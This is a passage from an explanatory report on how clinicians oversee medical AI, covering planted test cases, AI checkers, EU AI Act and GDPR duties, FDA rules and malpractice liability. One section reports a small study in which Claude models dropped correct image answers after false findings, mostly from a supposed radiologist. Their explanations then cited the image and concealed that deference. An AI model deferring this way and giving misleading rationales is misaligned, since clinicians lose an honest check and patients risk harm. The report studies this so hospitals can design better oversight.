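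Audits find errors after the fact and take up experts' time. Planted test cases work faster. Airport security services already use a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. A hospital could add old scans that carry deliberately wrong AI marks to a radiologist's list and tell her immediately whether she caught the error. This would give her practice at spotting errors and some of the feedback that ordinary work rarely provides.

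A few planted AI errors wouldn't measure a radiologist's performance precisely. If she caught 10 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, so hospitals would do better to pool the results of many radiologists. Planting too many errors could also lead her to reject correct advice, for example if the AI errs in 1% of real cases but planted errors raise the rate she sees to 6%. The hospital should tell her the real error rate, and must make sure that no planted error can reach a real patient's record. There appears to be little direct evidence on how well planted errors work in hospitals that use AI.

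### Can another AI do the checking?

A second AI could check every output without getting tired. The traffic lights in the nudge trial were a version of this, and a small experiment from August 2026 shows how such a checker can go wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model answered first from the image alone, then again after being given a false finding, either as the result of an analysis tool the model could choose to use or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

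| Model | Gave up a correct answer after a false tool result | Gave up a correct answer after a false claim from a "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

All four models usually deferred to the supposed radiologist. If a hospital used one of them to check a radiologist's report, and showed it the report first, its approval would be weak evidence that the report was correct. The newer models followed the false tool result less often, but not always because they recognized it as false. Sonnet 5 didn't use the tool in 7 of its 15 cases, so it never saw the false finding in those cases. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's result was true or false, which suggests that it mostly ignored the tool.

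The models' written explanations would not have revealed the problem. When a model gave up a correct answer, its explanation almost never mentioned a conflict with what it had been told, and usually cited the image. Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as normally curved but, when given the false claim, said the same diaphragm had lost its curve. A clinician who read only the second explanation would think the model had examined the image and agreed with the claim.

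Telling the models to verify automated findings against the image seemed to help three of them, but the evidence was too weak to be sure. The experiment was a small pilot, and the two kinds of false finding differed in more than their source. For example, the radiologist's claim was given as ordinary text, so the models may have been deferring to the user rather than to a radiologist. Roy and colleagues do not claim that the label alone made the difference.

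A checker should therefore examine the image before it receives anyone else's conclusion, as the AI should have done in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Even then, it will make mistakes, since Opus 5 answered only 72% of the questions correctly from the image alone. Suppose a hospital's main system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a checker challenges 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It raises 130 challenges, of which 35 are justified. The 870 unchallenged outputs still include 15 errors, and clinicians will probably look less closely at those outputs because two systems appear to agree.

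### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Change | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's opinion first | Clinicians miss or ignore good advice | One trial with 70 physicians and no planted errors | May anchor the clinician |
| Clinician's opinion first | Automation bias | Same trial; no protection in Schlicker's experiment | Takes longer; the AI may copy the clinician |
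| Warning lights | Accepting wrong advice | One preprint with 72 physicians | False reassurance when the light is green |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Rejecting correct advice | One trial with 101 radiologists | More to read; no fewer errors accepted than with a bare diagnosis |
| Flags instead of recommendations | Adopting the AI's bias | One experiment with 438 clinicians | Good advice may lose influence |
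| Separate roles | Automation bias and algorithm aversion | Mostly a proposal | No clinician checks some of the cases |
| Independent second reader | Missed disease | Screening studies, but few randomised trials | Many disagreements to settle |
| Override logs with sampled audits | Poor checking that nobody notices | Little direct evidence | Expert time; errors come to light late |
| Planted cases | Inattention | Little direct evidence in hospitals | Extra work; possible distrust |
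| A second AI as checker | Too little time to check | The warning-light trial and a 20-case pilot | Shared errors and false challenges |

Some of these changes make clinicians more willing to accept all advice, correct or wrong, and others make them less willing. Whether a change helps depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose correct advice raises clinicians' accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, clinicians gain 90 correct answers and lose 30, for a net gain of 60. Wording that halves the influence of all advice would cut that gain to 30. If 300 outputs are wrong, clinicians gain 70 correct answers and lose 90, for a net loss of 20, and the same wording would cut that loss to 10.

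A hospital whose AI is usually right should therefore prefer changes that help clinicians distinguish good advice from bad, such as a reliable warning light, over changes that reduce the influence of all the AI's advice. Selective prediction is also meant to help clinicians make this distinction, but in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues it left more of the ill patients untreated than having no AI.

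The right change also depends on which mistake clinicians are making. The Kenyan clinical officers mostly ignored good alerts, so gentler wording would probably have made their decisions worse. Dratsch's radiologists instead needed help resisting wrong ratings. A hospital that doesn't know which mistake its staff tend to make could first audit a few hundred accepted and rejected outputs.

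## What do law and liability expect of the clinician?

European law will require hospitals to follow some of the good practices described in the previous section, such as keeping logs and training the people who oversee a system. Courts usually get involved only after a patient has come to harm, and must then decide whether someone was careless.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, in this case usually a hospital. Article 14 applies to providers of high-risk systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must enable the people who oversee a system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

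- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the Act requires only that providers help overseers stay aware of it. Nobody has to show that overseers resist it. The physicians in Pakistan had been trained to judge language models critically, but planted errors still misled them. Monitoring for malfunctions is at least as hard as resisting the bias, since most of Schlicker's participants did not notice that their AI had got worse. The Act does not warn about algorithm aversion, which was the bigger problem in the Kenyan clinics.

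In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause automation bias, and that awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. A software company can't shorten a radiologist's worklist. And if she accepts a wrong flag, a regulator can't easily tell whether she was unaware of the bias or had good reason to trust the system.

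The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Hospitals must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it endangers patients. The article doesn't mention time, although "support" could include it. In the screening example, reviewing the flags takes 180 hours, and the article doesn't specify how many of those hours the hospital must provide.

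Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. If a screening AI clears a woman who is diagnosed with cancer 18 months later, a hospital that kept the logs for only six months could no longer check what the AI had shown the radiologist. A period suited to screening is therefore arguably much longer, and other laws may require longer retention.

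Article 14 does not require a second person to confirm a cancer diagnosis, as it does for matches made by systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border control, nobody may act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

### When the rules will apply to medical devices

These duties don't bind hospitals yet because the Digital Omnibus postponed them. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

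For AI in medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that medical device law is listed in Annex I, and that a device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. This covers most diagnostic and decision support software, but not some simple devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. The 2028 date may not apply to emergency triage systems, because Annex III lists them separately. Software that only drafts visit notes may not be a medical device, in which case Articles 14 and 26 might never apply to it.

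Even in 2028 the rules may not apply to every device. The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market, and under its original wording the high-risk rules cover these only if their design changes significantly. The Commission can also limit the Act's requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. In December 2025 it proposed making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, had lobbied for a single set of rules and complained that industrial AI was given an exemption while medical devices were not.

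### The patient's right to a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, for example if the patient explicitly consents.

A doctor's signature alone doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) quotes official guidance that the human involvement must be meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who approves a list of results without opening them would probably fail this test.

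A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may extend the right further. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculated credit scores that lenders used to decide whether to grant loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (Van Kolfschooten, 2024) examines what this could mean for patients. If courts treat medical scores the same way, a risk score that clinicians nearly always follow could count as the decision, even though a clinician signs the form. Automation bias would then have legal as well as clinical consequences. But the ruling was about credit, and clinicians can also agree with a score often because it is good and they have checked it.

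In medicine, Article 22 of the GDPR applies most clearly to a gatekeeper system that clears mammograms with no human reading. A woman who objected might still gain little. Van Kolfschooten points out that her right to physical integrity lets her refuse an automated procedure but doesn't guarantee her an alternative without AI. The AI Act's right to an explanation excludes decisions made with AI medical devices.

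### What American clinicians must be able to review

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. It also must not analyse medical images, so radiology software can't qualify even if it explains its recommendations well.

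The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which the agency revised in January 2026, sets out what the clinician needs for this review. The software or its labelling should describe:

- its purpose and the patients it is meant for
- the data it needs
- how the algorithm works, in plain language, with the data behind it and the results of clinical testing
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values

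The FDA also considers that a clinician who must act urgently may not have time for such a review. Before the revision, software that offered a single recommendation instead of several options fell outside the exemption. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The software must meet these conditions to escape regulation, but they don't require the clinician to review anything. A manufacturer can supply documentation that nobody opens, just as some participants in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues did not open the drug references.

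Some states go further and reserve particular decisions for clinicians. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The law covers only the error of wrongly restricting care, since an insurer may still let software approve care automatically.

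Requiring a physician to make the decision doesn't ensure that the physician thinks about the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor would struggle to satisfy California's law in 1.2 seconds, but it would be much harder to challenge an insurer whose doctors spent a minute on each claim.

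### How jurors judge a missed flag

Malpractice law requires clinicians to take the care that a reasonable colleague would. In the United States, lay jurors usually decide whether a clinician did so. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how jurors might decide. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the study.

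The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. Doctors wanted to give the drug t-PA, which can make a brain bleed worse, so a radiologist first checked a CT scan for bleeding. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed, so the patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the flag. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then again with the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times.

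After a single reading, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) after two readings. The difference is about 22 percentage points, but with groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33.

The second radiologist made the same mistake as the first, but made it twice. Participants may have seen his first reading as proof that he had thought for himself. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that Bernstein and colleagues also expect double reading to reduce anchoring and automation bias. But Schlicker's participants did no better when the AI failed, even if they had answered before seeing its advice. A hospital that adopts double reading could therefore reduce its radiologists' legal risk without missing fewer bleeds.

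The participants answered an online survey without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The study also doesn't show whether a double reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

### Blame for the hospital

Patients can also blame the hospital. Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science reports that in two 2026 studies led by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim, people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when an adverse event involved AI than when it involved only a human physician.

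These reactions were weaker when the physician had actively worked with the AI by interpreting and validating its recommendations. A physician who simply relied on the AI gave the hospital little protection. Many people who consider a lawsuit may never file one, but the result still gives hospitals a self-interested reason to ensure that physicians properly review the AI's recommendations. It also gives hospitals a reason to choose the less expensive option of making the review only appear genuine.

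### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. In her account, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after the autopilot disconnected.

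Holm and colleagues describe a medical case that fits Elish's term, though they don't use it. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. Her department's guideline is to use an AI system, which she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% chance of condition A, which fits the symptoms, so she starts the treatment for A. But the patient has condition E, for which that treatment is very risky. By ordinary legal principles, she is negligent if an emergency specialist would have decided correctly. Yet Holm and colleagues think her working conditions made her likely to make the mistake. To her, overruling the system might feel like overruling a senior colleague on the phone.

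The case for excusing her is slightly weaker than it looks. Even if the 76% is perfectly calibrated, 24 in 100 such patients have something else, and she can see that on the screen. If the treatment is dangerous for people with E, a careful doctor might rule out E first. Whether she can fairly be expected to do this depends on how busy she is and whether anyone has told her about the danger, both of which the hospital controls.

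Defenders of personal responsibility reply that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result, and there is some evidence for this. In a flight simulation published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer automation errors than the others. But they had instruments that showed when the automation was wrong, so checking more carefully could reveal its mistakes. Holding a radiologist responsible doesn't help her detect a tumour she can't see, or give her more time to check.

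Each argument therefore seems right about a different kind of failure. It is reasonable to blame a clinician who had the evidence and the time but didn't look. If she lacked either, blaming her does little to protect the next patient and reduces the pressure on those who could fix the problem. Radiologists are divided. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

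A new EU directive will make it easier to sue the manufacturer. It treats software as a product, so patients harmed by software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They will still have to show that the software was defective, which may be difficult if it was wrong about them but is right about most people.

Holm and colleagues prefer no-fault compensation, as in New Zealand, where patients with an unexpected treatment injury receive payments without having to prove anyone was at fault. Clinicians then have less reason to hide errors, which would help hospitals learn how often the AI is wrong. But more patients qualify, so costs tend to rise, and clinicians and hospitals lose whatever deterrent a lawsuit provides.

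### Defensive agreement

Legal scholars once worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI, since courts tend to favour standard care and AI might recommend otherwise. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran an experiment with 2,000 American adults, who did not judge doctors more harshly for accepting nonstandard AI advice than for rejecting it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

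Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her physician gave her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

| Dose given | AI recommended | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
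|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard | The other dose | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Nonstandard | The same dose | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Nonstandard | The other dose | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Among US adults, agreement with the AI raised the physician's rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the physician gave, slightly more than giving the standard dose did. Among German physicians, agreement raised the rating significantly only when the dose was nonstandard, and among German adults only when it was standard. No group rated a physician significantly worse for agreeing with the AI. The differences are small and reflect opinions rather than verdicts, but they give physicians in both countries who expect a lawsuit some reason to side with the AI.

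Fear of a lawsuit can therefore lower the risk at which a clinician acts on a flag. In the section on thresholds, the right threshold was *H*/(*H* + *B*), where *H* is the harm of follow-up to a healthy person and *B* its benefit to an ill one. A clinician who worries about being sued adds a cost to herself, *L*, if she dismisses a flag and the patient turns out to be ill:

$$p^* = \frac{H}{H+B+L}$$

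If *B* is 19 times *H*, the threshold without *L* is 5%. If the clinician gives her own legal risk as much weight as the patient's benefit, the threshold drops to 2.6%. Suppose that 500 of the 1,080 flagged people in the screening example still have a 3% risk after she has looked at their scans. She ought to dismiss these flags because the risk is below 5%, but she sends all 500 people for follow-up because it is above 2.6%. This finds 15 ill people and gives 485 healthy ones a needless test. That is about 32 false positives for each ill person found, while the benefit to patients justifies at most 19.

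When the AI raises no flag, liability gives the radiologist some cover for a false negative. In earlier research by Bernstein's group, participants were less likely to fault a radiologist for a wrong reading if the AI had made the same mistake. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow on an unflagged scan therefore has less to fear from ignoring it. Since liability also pushes her toward false positives when the AI does flag a scan, she ends up closer to the manufacturer's threshold in both cases, and the hospital loses part of the independent judgment it expected from her.

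Avoiding AI may not protect clinicians from liability for long. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses when a validated tool becomes so established and accessible that professionals can reasonably be expected to consider it. After that point, a clinician might have to explain why she didn't use it.

None of these experiments measured whether fear of liability changes what clinicians do. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named lawsuits as a source of stress. Some hospitals also store the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could find a dismissed flag years later. But the cardiologists in the aortic stenosis study missed many severe cases that the AI had flagged, so agreeing with the AI to avoid lawsuits is far from universal. Agreeing can also lead to a lawsuit. If the stroke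 patient had not had a bleed, a clinician who agreed with the false flag could have withheld a drug he needed, and he might have sued.

Jurors judged radiologists less harshly when they knew the AI's error rates. In the screening example, a radiologist's lawyer could point out that eleven of every twelve flags are false, so dismissing one is usually correct. That defence is available only if the hospital has measured the rate. At present, a clinician may have to explain in writing why she overrode the AI but not why she agreed with it, which makes agreeing easier. Hospitals could ask for the same short note in both cases, which would also leave a record of her reasoning.
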